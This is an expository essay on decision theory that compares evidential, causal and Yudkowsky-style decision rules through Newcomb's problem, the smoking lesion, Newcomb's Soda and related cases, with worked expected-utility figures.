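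The best-known version is about smoking. In the 1950s, when the link between cigarettes and cancer became widely known, tobacco companies suggested that a gene might cause both cancer and the desire to smoke, and they were counting on people who believed this to keep smoking. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks what such a person should do. Suppose smoking adds 1 to her utility whether or not she gets cancer, and cancer subtracts 10. Her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. The evidential expected utility of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of not smoking is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. EDT therefore appears to tell her not to smoke, just as it would if smoking caused cancer. On the causal mapping, however, smoking is better by 1, whatever her credence that she has the gene.

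Smoking really does cause cancer, however, and a king who takes other men's wives really might provoke a revolt. Yudkowsky worries that readers will answer from what they know of the world instead of from the story, so he substitutes chewing gum. In his version a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection. The death rates are these:

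| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers of the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Non-carriers | 8% | 11% |

Yudkowsky adds that 90 per cent of chewers die, which cannot be right because the death rate is at most 89 per cent in both groups of chewers. But the example works with other figures. If 95 per cent of chewers and 5 per cent of abstainers carry the gene, about 85 per cent of chewers and about 15 per cent of abstainers die. Chewers die much more often overall, even though chewing lowers the risk by 10 percentage points for carriers and by 3 for non-carriers. On the causal mapping, someone who thinks she has an even chance of carrying the gene has a 48.5 per cent chance of dying if she chews and 55 per cent if she doesn't.

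### A million dollars in trust

A gene can replace the predictor in Newcomb's problem, with the same prizes and odds. Suppose a charity tested every newborn for a harmless gene and put $1,000,000 in trust for each child without it. The gene's only effect is to make people more likely to accept a particular offer of an extra $1,000. Among people who refuse the offer, 90 per cent lack the gene, and among people who accept, 90 per cent carry it. An adult who cares only about money and does not know whether she carries the gene now receives the offer.

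If she refuses, she has a 0.9 probability of $1,000,000 and a 0.1 probability of nothing. If she accepts, she has a 0.9 probability of $1,000 and a 0.1 probability of $1,001,000. This is the evidential mapping of Newcomb's problem, with refusing in place of taking one box. The causal mapping also matches. If she thinks she is equally likely to refuse or accept, her credence that she has a trust is 0.5, which makes refusing worth $500,000 and accepting worth $501,000.

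The observer's game shared only its evidential mapping with Newcomb's problem, so causal theorists could treat the two differently. This case shares both its evidential and its causal mapping with Newcomb's problem. Anyone who would take one box from the predictor but accept the $1,000 from the charity must therefore reject the mapping thesis on both readings, or find some other mapping on which the cases differ. Nozick asked one-boxers who would follow dominance in his hereditary cases what difference could justify following it there but not in Newcomb's problem.

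### No difference

Causal decision theorists see no relevant difference between the cases. Gibbard and Harper say that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Solomon's. On this view, the agent should take the extra $1,000 in both cases, because refusing it can neither create the trust nor put the million in the box. An evidential theorist could agree that the cases are alike and refuse the money in both, but she would then have to advise people to give up a protective gum because chewing it is a bad sign.

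Nozick's condition on arguing from a parallel still requires causal theorists to explain why the gene cases seem clearer than Newcomb's. He mentioned a possible reason, which is that we can explain the agent's genes without mentioning anything she does, but we can't explain why the box is full without mentioning her act, because the predictor filled it in the belief that she would take only that box. A causal theorist can treat this difference as the source of an illusion, since a belief about a future act is not an effect of the act. A one-boxer can say it is the difference Nozick asked for, but then needs a theory on which it matters.

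Nozick's averaging of evidential and causal expected utilities could explain why someone might take one box and yet go on smoking, because the evidential stakes are enormous compared with the causal ones in Newcomb's problem and may not be in the smoking case. But it gives no reason to take one box and yet accept the $1,000 in the trust case, where the stakes are the same as in Newcomb's problem. With equal weights, refusing the $1,000 and one-boxing each score 700,000, while accepting it and two-boxing each score 301,000. An averager makes matching choices in these two cases whatever the weights.

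### Knowing one's own inclinations

Some evidential theorists accept that the agent should smoke, chew gum and take the charity's $1,000, and argue that this follows from EDT because the agent usually has better evidence about the gene than her act provides. If the gene leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, then someone who feels the desire already has evidence that she has the gene, and smoking adds no further evidence.

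Suppose the woman with the charity's offer notices a strong pull towards the $1,000, which makes her 90 per cent confident that she carries the gene. If her choice would tell her nothing more about the gene, her chance of having a trust is 10 per cent whether she accepts or refuses. Accepting is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000, and refusing is worth 100,000. If instead she feels no pull, and so is 90 per cent confident that she has a trust, accepting is worth 901,000 and refusing 900,000. Under EDT, she should accept either way. The statistics about other people haven't changed, but they no longer give the right probabilities for her.

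Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, traces the name to a thought experiment in which the agent's little finger tickles just when the predictor has put the million in the box. The tickle would tell her all she needed to know, so her choice would carry no further news. Ellery Eells, who developed the defence in the early 1980s, did not rely on a bodily sensation. His "metatickle" is a proposition T that describes the agent's beliefs and desires. If C is the common cause and A is an act, his first premise is that C affects the act only through those beliefs and desires:

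P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

His second premise is that the agent knows T, so that P(T) = 1 and T drops out:

P(A | C) = P(A | not C)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so it follows that

P(C | A) = P(C | not A)

If the woman knows her own inclinations, her act gives her no further evidence about the gene or about anything the gene causes by a separate route. The evidential and causal mappings then coincide, and the dominant act is best on both. This is consistent with the evidential reading of the mapping thesis, because the thesis concerns mappings as the agent sees them, and her evidential mapping differs from the one we calculated from the population figures.

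Richard Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He held that an agent should act on the preferences she has at the end of deliberation, when she can anticipate her own choice, so she should choose what she expects to favour once she has decided. He and Eells both applied their proposals to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor worked from a brain state that affects the agent's choice only through beliefs and desires she knows about, her choice is no evidence about whether the million is there, and an evidential theorist who follows Eells takes both boxes.

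In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed, an evidentialist, uses the tickle defence for medical cases but still favours one box in Newcomb's problem. These positions are consistent if the predictor's record holds up among people with the same known motives. Suppose that, among players with the same motives, those who took one box found the million nine times in ten and those who took both found it one time in ten. A player who knew her motives would still get evidence from her choice about whether the million was there, because the forecasts track something about the choice beyond the motives. When a gene works by producing a desire, a person who already knows she has the desire gets no further evidence about the gene from her choice.

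### Causes the agent cannot see

Nozick had noticed a related weakness in his own example. The son's preference for the academic life ought to be as strong a sign of the inherited tendency as choosing it would be, so choosing sport against that preference should not reassure him. The example seems to need a tendency that people can detect from their decisions but not from their preferences. Nozick was unsure how to fill in the details coherently.

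Yudkowsky tries to supply such a case with Newcomb's Soda. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal probability, and then choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Chocolate Soda causes a subconscious desire for chocolate, and Vanilla Soda causes one for vanilla. Subjects can discover the desire only by seeing what they pick. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla receives $1,000. Ninety per cent of those who chose chocolate had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90 per cent of those who chose vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda. The lotteries are again those of Newcomb's problem, so EDT favours chocolate on the population figures.

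The subjects cannot introspect the desire, so they don't know T, and Eells's second premise fails. By contrast, the post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* describes a lesion that no test can detect but that makes people enjoy smoking, and a smoker can usually tell whether she enjoys it.

An evidential theorist can still question whether the 90 per cent applies to her. Half the subjects drink each soda, so the figures imply that 90 per cent of Chocolate Soda drinkers eat chocolate, as do 10 per cent of Vanilla Soda drinkers. But someone who works out what EDT recommends and then follows it makes the same choice after either soda. If she knows this, her choice is no evidence about her soda, so vanilla is worth 501,000 and chocolate 500,000. For the correlation to apply to her, the soda would have to interfere with her reasoning or with her acting on it. Yudkowsky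 finds such interference believable because people so readily rationalise an answer they already prefer.

Eells did not think a common cause would work by changing how a rational agent decides. According to Khan, he expected whatever made the agent rational, such as her training, to overwhelm any such influence. This seems reasonable for a gene that makes people like cigarettes, but not for a case Yudkowsky takes from Weiner. In that case, some people are robots without knowing it. Robots are programmed to rescue others whenever they can, and they have rockets in their heels that fire when a rescue needs them. A friend lies injured at the bottom of a mineshaft. Nearly all humans in this position decide not to jump, while all robots jump. Jumping is excellent evidence that one has rockets, and the common cause is the program that makes the decision. The decision may still be informative to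 an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires, because two agents with the same beliefs and desires could run different programs.

### Slips between choice and act

The defence also works only if the agent does what she chooses. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) grants for the sake of argument that self-knowledge makes her *choice* uninformative about the common cause, but objects that her *act* may still be informative. In his example, which comes from Bas van Fraassen, two prisoners are deciding whether to inform on each other. Each may slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and each tends to slip when the other does.

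The same thing can happen with the trust. Suppose the woman knows her motives completely, is evenly split about what to choose, and thinks it equally likely that she does or doesn't carry the gene. But the gene also affects whether people carry out their choices. Carriers who choose to refuse say yes by mistake one time in five, non-carriers who choose to accept say no by mistake just as often, and there are no other slips. Then 60 per cent of carriers and 40 per cent of non-carriers end up accepting, so saying yes is evidence of the gene. Refusing has an evidential expected utility of 600,000, and accepting has one of 401,000. More knowledge of her beliefs and desires would not help, because they do not cause the slips.

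Evidential theorists can exclude such cases by requiring that slips be symmetric. Among carriers, for example, choosing to refuse and then accepting would have to be as likely as choosing to accept and then refusing. Eells and Sober propose a condition of this kind in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*. They argue that if an agent expects her act to fit the correlation however she deliberates, she should not think the problem suitable for rational decision at all. If the correlation overrides her choice only some of the time, they say, the problem is unsuitable to that degree, and EDT goes wrong only to that degree.

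Armendt replies that deliberation is pointless only when the act is inevitable. The act of the woman with the charity's offer is far from inevitable, since even carriers who choose to refuse do so four times in five. And even if suitability comes in degrees, EDT still gives the wrong answer in problems that are suitable to a considerable degree.

A defender of EDT could meet this objection by evaluating the woman's choices instead of her acts. Choosing to accept would then be worth 500,900 and choosing to refuse 500,100, because her choice is not evidence about the gene and only the extra $1,000 affects the comparison. EDT would agree with CDT again, but its recommendation would depend on whether we describe her options as inner choices or as acts.

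Other writers doubt that EDT and CDT ever disagree in realistic cases. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow reviews a collection in which José Luis Bermúdez argues that someone in a realistic case can gather all the readily available information about the earlier cause before deciding. Her choice will then tell her nothing new, and EDT and CDT will agree. Reuben Stern argues in the same collection that the dispute depends on whether a choice can be an intervention, meaning an event that is independent of its usual causes. If accepting the $1,000 is an intervention, it is no evidence of the gene, and EDT recommends it. Gallow objects that only the evidential theorist's verdict depends on whether the choice is an intervention. A causal theorist would accept the $1,000 whether or not her choice was predictable, so the two sides would still disagree about how to choose even if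 they agreed on what a choice is.

### Committing before the cause

Yudkowsky thinks that the cases differ, and that we can find the difference by asking what each agent would commit to before the cause is settled. A causal theorist who could bind herself before the predictor examines her would commit to taking one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill that box. An evidential theorist who could bind herself before drinking the soda would commit to eating vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get. The two theories therefore agree about early commitments, even where they disagree about later choices. The values below assume the usual 90 per cent figures, and each cell lists the value of the option without the extra $1,000 first.

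| | Choosing late, evidential mapping | Choosing late, causal mapping | Committing early, either mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 900,000 and 101,000 | 500,000 and 501,000 | 900,000 and 101,000 |
| Newcomb's Soda | 900,000 and 101,000 | 500,000 and 501,000 | 500,000 and 501,000 |

The last column gives the policy mapping, which differs between Newcomb's problem and the soda problem even though their entries in the other columns are the same. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem and eats vanilla in the soda problem can therefore satisfy the mapping thesis on the policy reading while violating it on the other two readings. Newcomb's problem also has a decision-type mapping, but the soda problem, like the diligence exam, has none.

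The test is harder to apply to a gene, because nobody can commit herself before her own conception. If the woman with the charity's offer signed a binding promise to refuse, her signature might be evidence that she was a non-carrier, and an evidential theorist would want to sign. We have to suppose instead that her parents could have bound her before she was conceived. They would have bound her to accept the $1,000, because this would not have changed her chance of a trust.

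Yudkowsky tried the two problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's Problem. One took both boxes and ate vanilla. The other three took one box and also chose vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. Two of the three thought their answers were perfectly consistent, and the third suspected an inconsistency but didn't change either answer. Yudkowsky admits that the sample is tiny, but it shows that some people who take one box are not following EDT, which recommends chocolate given the figures in the problem.

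He also uses the test to argue that both theories are inconsistent over time. An evidential theorist who expects to choose chocolate after drinking the soda would pay almost $1,000 beforehand to be bound to vanilla. The tickle defence would lead her to eat vanilla anyway, but the desires are hidden so that she can't rely on it. A causal theorist would likewise pay to be bound to one box before the prediction, though she would want both boxes after it. Yet eating vanilla after a given soda has the same outcome whenever the subject decides to do it, and the predictor recognises someone who decides late to take one box as reliably as someone who decides early.

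A causal theorist can protest that the early commitment causes the million to be there, while the late choice merely accompanies it. An evidential theorist can likewise protest that her choice has a different news value before and after the soda. Yudkowsky thinks we must accept both excuses or neither, and he would accept neither, because he judges choices only by the outcome the agent receives. He concedes that he has not yet justified this standard. Causal theorists can reject the evidential theorist's excuse and keep their own, since they hold that causal influence is relevant to choice and news value is not.

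According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of two-boxing hold that before the prediction is made, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition causes a favourable prediction. Taking one box is still irrational when the time comes. A two-boxer may therefore have prepared badly and still choose correctly. On this view, the test shows which dispositions are worth acquiring, but a choice made after the cause is fixed needs a separate assessment. Yudkowsky replies that the two-boxer wishes in advance that she decided differently, whereas a gum-chewer who carries the gene wishes only that she had different genes.

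Some who reject CDT disagree with Yudkowsky on the gene cases. The post *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* starts from his chewing-gum example and proposes adding evidential reasoning to theories such as his timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.

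## Prizes for how an agent reasons rather than for what it chooses

Two people who both chew gum can have different prospects because only one of them carries the gene. People can also fare differently after the same choice because they reached it in different ways. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example, the Alphabetical Box. Box A contains $1,000 and box B contains $2,000. A superintelligence that can read the agent's thoughts will kill her daughter unless she chooses by taking the box whose label comes first in the alphabet. If she takes A because she has worked out that this would save her daughter, the superintelligence will still kill the child, because the agent chose by consequences.

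In a milder version, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box A only if it expects the agent to choose alphabetically. Box B still holds $2,000. An agent who weighs consequences should expect A to be empty, so she takes B. Agents who choose alphabetically get the million, but Yudkowsky does not think this makes them more rational. The predictor is prejudiced in favour of one way of choosing, and the agent who weighs consequences could not have got the million just by taking A.

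Two-boxers say much the same about Newcomb's problem, so one-boxers have to explain why the excuse works in only one of the two cases. Yudkowsky's explanation relies on the decision-type mapping, which the Alphabetical Box lacks. There, some agents who take A get a million and others get nothing, depending on how they came to take it.

### Wishing for a different rule

A computer program that could edit its own code might save the daughter by adding an exception that makes it alphabetise this once without calculating anything. If the superintelligence accepts this, editing the code is an ordinary act with a good effect, and both EDT and CDT recommend it. Yudkowsky calls a decision rule reflectively inconsistent when an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. A severe enough threat can make any rule reflectively inconsistent, so reflective inconsistency alone does not show that a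 rule is irrational.

He therefore looks for "fair" problems, in which doing worse than other agents reflects badly on an agent's rationality. The agent has to foresee the loss, and the loss has to be systematic, because people sometimes win lotteries they were foolish to enter. Even these conditions are too weak, because a gum-chewer with the gene can also foresee doing worse than other people, yet she wishes only for different genes.

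A causal theorist who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor tomorrow wishes for a different rule, because adding an exception to hers today has the same benefit as committing early to taking one box. She could refuse out of pride in her rationality, but then she would be consistent only because she values her rule above anything it could get her. Yudkowsky admits that nobody has a general method for comparing decision rules in this way, so we have to compare them one problem at a time.

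### Problems that depend only on the decision

Yudkowsky's main condition on a fair problem is that all agents who make the same decision face the same prospects, however they reached it. Past results cannot show that a problem meets this condition. He imagines two vaccines whose side effects depend on a person's genotype:

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| First genotype | Sick for a week | Sick for a month |
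| Second genotype | Sick for a week | Sick for a day |

By coincidence, everyone who has tried vaccine B has had the first genotype. In the records, therefore, A always leads to a week of illness and B to a month, as if genotype made no difference. If people know their genotypes and the facts in the table, those with the first genotype are right to choose A and those with the second are foolish to, even though both groups are sick for a week.

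The definition therefore applies to the mechanism that produces the payoffs. A problem is decision-determined if no step of the mechanism uses any property of the agent except her decision-type, which is what she chooses in a decision she actually faces at some point in the problem. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism uses her decision-type when the predictor fills the box and when she takes her boxes. The mechanism may involve chance, so the problem is still decision-determined if the predictor errs one time in ten. It would not be if the predictor were right about 90 per cent of impulsive people and 60 per cent of careful ones, because the predictor's accuracy would then depend on whether the agent is impulsive or careful.

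Nozick's original version fails the condition because a footnote adds that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will let a coin flip decide. An agent who takes only the opaque box because the coin landed heads can then expect nothing, while one who makes the same choice by reasoning can expect a million. Yudkowsky removes this complication by assuming that the agent has no coin or that the predictor can foresee how it will land.

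A problem is action-determined if the mechanism refers only to actions the agent has already performed. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since we can replace "what she did" with "what she does in that decision", but the reverse does not hold.

| | What the payoff depends on | Action-determined | Decision-determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's game | The boxes she has taken | Yes | Yes |
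| Newcomb's problem, no coin rule | The boxes she takes, including before she takes them | No | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with Nozick's coin rule | The boxes she takes and whether she flips a coin | No | No |
| Gum gene | Whether she chews and whether she has the gene | No | No |
| Alphabetical Box | The box she takes and how she chose it | No | No |

Yudkowsky proposes that CDT is the right theory for action-determined problems, where no rule does better than CDT. Some problems with predictors are of this kind. If a predictor relies entirely on an agent's behaviour in earlier rounds, a causal theorist can take one box now so that the million is in the opaque box next time. But if the records show that people who take one box for five rounds and both boxes in the sixth usually find the opaque box empty in the sixth, the predictor is not relying on reputation, and the causal theorist has no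 causal reason to build a reputation.

Even a predictor who cares about reputation may give her no reason to take one box if the number of rounds is fixed. In the last of five rounds she would take both boxes, and a predictor who understands her reasoning would leave the box empty. She then gains nothing by taking one box in the fourth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

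### Gloria

Yudkowsky argues for the decision-type mapping by imagining an agent, Gloria, who is built for decision-determined problems. We can set out his argument in five steps.

1. In a decision-determined problem, each decision has a lottery attached to it, and the list of lotteries is the same for every agent.
2. Gloria knows the list.
3. She works out the expected utility of each lottery and makes the decision whose lottery has the highest.
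4. Because she makes that decision, she has the corresponding decision-type and receives that lottery.
5. Any other agent also makes one of the decisions on the list and receives its lottery, so no other agent has better prospects by Gloria's utilities.

In Newcomb's problem, Gloria takes one box because that choice gives her the lottery with the higher expected utility. The argument is about expected utility, so a lucky two-boxer will still sometimes leave with more than she does.

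Much of this is true by construction. The first step restates the definition of a decision-determined problem, the second and third describe Gloria, and the fifth is the fact that the largest number on a list is at least as large as the others. We could design a similar agent for problems that depend on genotype as well as on decisions, by giving her the full table and telling her which row applies. Yudkowsky notes that Gloria could be a short computer program, and at this stage he makes "no claim that Gloria is rational". He later defends her at length but doesn't claim to have shown that CDT is irrational.

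Yudkowsky's substantive claim is that causal theorists would want to become like Gloria. His example is Reena, a causal agent who can make binding resolutions but does not know what problem she will face. If she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do, later predictors will treat her as they treat Gloria, so the resolution has good effects by causal standards. He concludes that Reena turns herself wholly into Gloria. This goes too far, because a resolution made at noon cannot influence a brain scan taken that morning. If a predictor has already used the morning scan to fill a box or leave it empty, resolving to take one box would cost Reena $1,000 and gain her nothing. She would therefore differ from Gloria by making an exception for predictions based on evidence from before her resolution.

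A causal theorist would disagree with the fourth step. She accepts that Gloria receives the lottery for one-boxers, but denies that Gloria gets it *by* choosing one box. Yudkowsky defends Gloria with a story about two buttons. A brown button pays a man called Randy $1,000, while an orange button pays him $10,000 but also cancels a deposit of $1,000,000 due on Wednesday. If Randy knows about the deposit but ignores it when deciding, he presses orange and ends up $991,000 worse off than if he had pressed brown. Yudkowsky thinks a two-boxer makes the same kind of omission, because she knows that her decision-type influenced the box but does not let this affect her decision.

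The comparison assumes what is in dispute. Pressing the orange button stops the deposit, but taking both boxes does not remove money from the opaque one. Gloria's choice reveals her type, but two-boxers deny that this gives her control over what her type has already influenced.

Gloria is of interest mainly if people actually face problems that are decision-determined but not action-determined. Yudkowsky answers that people constantly guess what others will do, as a driver might before deciding whether to rescue a stranded hitchhiker. If the way others treat someone depends even 0.0001 on such guesses, he argues, CDT's calculations will be slightly off. He concedes that these everyday cases are not purely decision-determined, because some people blush more readily than others and some are wrong about their own trustworthiness. The proof that nobody does better than Gloria therefore does not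 cover these cases.

### Rewards for predicted irrationality

Gibbard and Harper had already answered the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" by saying that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality can make irrational people rich. Yudkowsky responds by comparing two predictors. One hates the followers of some theory, Q, and leaves the opaque box empty for all of them, whatever they choose. Followers of Q do badly, but they may as well take both boxes, as everyone else does. Newcomb's predictor does not care which theory someone follows. Someone who takes one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet is as likely to find the million as someone who does so after calculating expected utilities.

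In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) also denies that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. Greene reads Gibbard and Harper as saying only that the predictor rewards one-boxing, which they consider irrational. On this reading, their reply is accurate, but a one-boxer has no reason to accept it.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, reached a similar conclusion, though he was a two-boxer. He asked whether everyone could agree that a predictor can make the irrational rich, whichever theory of rationality is right, and answered that evidential theorists can consistently deny it. To show this, he imagined the predictor announcing that it will now leave a million only for people it expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational.

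Let *x* be the agent's credence that the million is there given that she takes one box, and *y* her credence that it is there given that she takes both. EDT favours one box when *x* exceeds *y* by more than 0.001, because the transparent box contains a thousandth of a million dollars. If the predictor is accurate enough, there are three cases:

- If EDT favours both boxes, the million goes to people who take one. Then *x* is near 1 and *y* is near 0, so EDT favours one box.
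- If EDT favours one box, the million goes to people who take both. Then *x* is near 0 and *y* is near 1, so EDT favours both boxes.
- If EDT ranks the options equally, nobody gets the million. Then *x* and *y* are both near 0, so EDT favours both boxes.

The predictor cannot carry out its new policy because each case is contradictory. If it convincingly announces a large prize for a choice, that choice becomes rational according to EDT. An evidential theorist can lose such a prize only by surprise, whereas the causal theorist in Newcomb's problem expects the loss. Someone suggested to Lewis that the agent might be certain she will take both boxes, which would leave *x* undefined and avoid the first contradiction. Lewis replied that she cannot be certain of that while she is still deliberating.

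The proof also works for Gloria. If a predictor promised a million for whichever decision she would *not* make, the promise would make her rank that decision first. To make her predictably poor, someone would have to penalise her for something other than her decision. This partly answers the charge that her success depends on a friendly predictor, but it does not show that she is right to ignore causation. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently maintain that the million was never available to them. He preferred to say that one-boxers are "pre-rewarded", since their choice does not cause the reward.

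James M. Joyce has a character called Rachel state the causal theorist's position. On Friday a psychologist deposits $1,000,000 in the account of each person he expects to refuse an offer of $1,000. On Monday he makes the offer to Rachel, who accepts, and to her friend Irene, who refuses. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the type who refuses. But she says that she wishes she had Irene's options, and that this does not commit her to approving of Irene's choice.

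Yudkowsky objects that Rachel wishes only to be someone who refuses, for whatever reason, and that her wish has nothing to do with Irene's genes, upbringing or decision theory. Rachel can accept this and still say that by Monday the psychologist has already acted on her type, so her type is as much a part of her circumstances as a gene is.

Yudkowsky also distrusts arguments that a choice is irrational because it looks absurd. He imagines Abby, who takes the alphabetically first option whenever she has exactly four. She is offered a 90 per cent chance of $10,000, a 50 per cent chance of $1,000, a 10 per cent chance of $10 or an 8 per cent chance of $100. She takes the 8 per cent chance because "eight" comes first alphabetically, and no other choice would feel sensible to her. But she would have taken the 90 per cent chance if the 10 per cent chance had not been offered, so adding a poor option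 costs her almost $9,000 on average. She can recognise from this that her principle is faulty, even though it feels natural to her.

Two-boxers can agree about Abby, because she could simply have taken the better lottery. They deny that Rachel could have taken the million.

### Equal opportunities

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops this defence of two-boxing. In a game called Bluecomb, an observer puts $1 million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and green-eyed people tend to take both. The one-boxers get rich only because of their eyes, and each wastes $1,000. EDT also recommends that they take both boxes, since they know their own eye colour and their choice gives them no further evidence about it.

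Suppose that Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. According to Wells, this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as blue eyes do in Bluecomb. It frequently gives them the opportunity to win a million, and when they choose, they can't control whether they have that opportunity. An argument from wealth to rationality is sound only if the agents had equal opportunities.

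One-boxers can point out that the two games work differently. A green-eyed person who takes one box in Bluecomb will almost certainly get nothing, whatever her reasons. In Newcomb's problem, anyone who takes one box has a 90 per cent chance of the million, so only people who take both boxes are excluded. Wells can accept these statistics, because by "opportunity" he means what an agent could cause to happen, given facts she does not control. In that sense, a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty never had an opportunity to win the million.

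Wells then tries to use the taunt against EDT in a problem where everyone has equal opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. People can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while those who pay lose $2,000 on average, so those who pay are both poorer and less rational.

He adds a predictor and a light. If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free, the light is on. If it contains the bill and the predictor expects her to pay, the light is off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to turn it on. The agent can look at the light before deciding about the box, or pay a fee of $2,000 to decide without looking. Assuming that the predictor is infallible, people who look at the light can expect these average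 results:

| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

The overall figures depend on how often each group sees the light on, which is a quarter of the time for people who pay and three-quarters of the time for people who don't.

If an evidential theorist looks at the light, she will prefer to pay for the box whether the light is on or off. She foresees this and wants to avoid it, because people who look and then pay lose $2,000 on average. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin determined what was in each person's box, so unequal opportunities cannot explain the difference.

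Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not presented a single decision problem in which his claim is true. He derives four possible problems from the example and argues that in each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT.

The table shows why it matters how we divide up the example. Among people who see the same light, those who pay for the box do better by $333. Wells could say that the people who pay had better opportunities, since everyone who pays after seeing the light on has the cheque, compared with two-thirds of those who take the box for free. If people could bind themselves to a plan at the start, EDT and CDT would both recommend looking and taking the box for free. The evidential theorist does worse only when we follow her through both stages, because she pays to avoid a choice that she expects to make but does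 not want to make.

If Gloria chooses a whole plan, she agrees with CDT here. The coin determines what is in the box, and paying for it or avoiding the light only costs money, so no plan averages more than $1,000. In Newcomb's problem she sides with EDT, and she gets the best available average in both problems.

Ahmed also attacks the defence from opportunity with a kind of example made famous by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Someone acts for her own reasons, but a bystander who can predict her choices would have made her act the same way if she had been about to do otherwise. Many philosophers think she is responsible for what she did even though she could not have done otherwise. Ahmed argues that we can treat such cases as Newcomb problems, and that anyone who defends two-boxing by appeal to opportunities must accept that certain opportunities are available in these cases too. This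 is uncomfortable only for two-boxers who think the bystander has removed the alternatives.

Bales agrees with Lewis in *Richness and rationality* that the argument from wealth does not settle whether CDT is adequate. This seems right as long as the two sides mean different things by "opportunity".

### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene suggests that the two sides are running different experiments. To test a drug, a pharmacist varies the drug and holds everything else fixed. A decision theorist can do the same in thought, but must first decide what to vary. If we vary the *act* and hold fixed everything it does not cause, accepting the psychologist's $1,000 always leaves people $1,000 richer than refusing it would. If we vary the *theory* that people use, the experiment has to start when they could adopt it, before the prediction. People whose theory tells them to refuse then tend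 to end up with a million dollars.

Greene prefers the second experiment because it seems odd to treat rationality as a handicap. He finds a precedent in Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and guessing at random would succeed half the time. Most people say heads, so pairs match much more often than that. Schelling inferred that a rule that works this well is rational whatever its justification.

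To keep the experiment fair, Greene assumes that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate. He also excludes prizes and penalties that depend on which theory someone holds. If a demon killed everyone who used CDT, that would not count against CDT, just as poisoning every patient who took a flu drug would not count against the drug. The Alphabetical Box is unfair for a similar reason.

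The experiment also gives the usual answer, which is to smoke, when a lesion causes both the habit and the cancer. Neither smoking nor the theory people follow affects whether they have the lesion, so following a theory that rules out smoking only deprives them of the pleasure. Greene can therefore recommend both taking one box and smoking, using only causal facts.

He reviews three theories that already judge rationality by success. David Gauthier held that an agent should carry out a plan if it was best to adopt it at some earlier time. He did not say which earlier time, though the best plan changes from one-boxing to two-boxing once the prediction has been made. Edward McClennen's agents keep the resolutions they have actually made, so they take both boxes if nobody warned them about the predictor in advance.

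Christopher Meacham's agents need no warning because they follow the strategy they would have chosen from their initial credences, before they had any evidence. On a causal reading, that choice depends on how likely they would have thought it that the prediction was still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, binding oneself to one box gains $999,000 if the prediction has not yet been made and loses $1,000 if it has. One-boxing is therefore the better strategy only if the credence that the prediction is still to come is above 0.001. Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence would have a definite credence about where in time she is, and he suggests that FDT might avoid the problem because it does not rely on causation or time.

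Greene's own test does not apply if the predictor acted before the agent was born, because no theory she adopts can have influenced the prediction. Greene says that such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. Gloria would still take one box, because her list of lotteries does not specify when the predictor acted.

A causal theorist can accept the results of both experiments but deny that the second is about rational choice, because the most profitable theory to hold may give bad advice in a particular case. Greene replies only that anyone who takes this view should accept that rational agents sometimes end up poorer, and should stop blaming the predictor for rewarding irrationality.

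### Which tests are fair

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that which theory makes people richer depends on how we measure success. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone unless she pays $1. Among people who face this demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. But a blackmailer who can recognise refusers will seldom threaten them, so refusers may do better over a lifetime. An engineer building a successful agent would take into account how its disposition to refuse affects the threats it receives. Schwarz thinks a better test of a theory is how well it does across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about, though he admits he cannot prove this to someone who disagrees.

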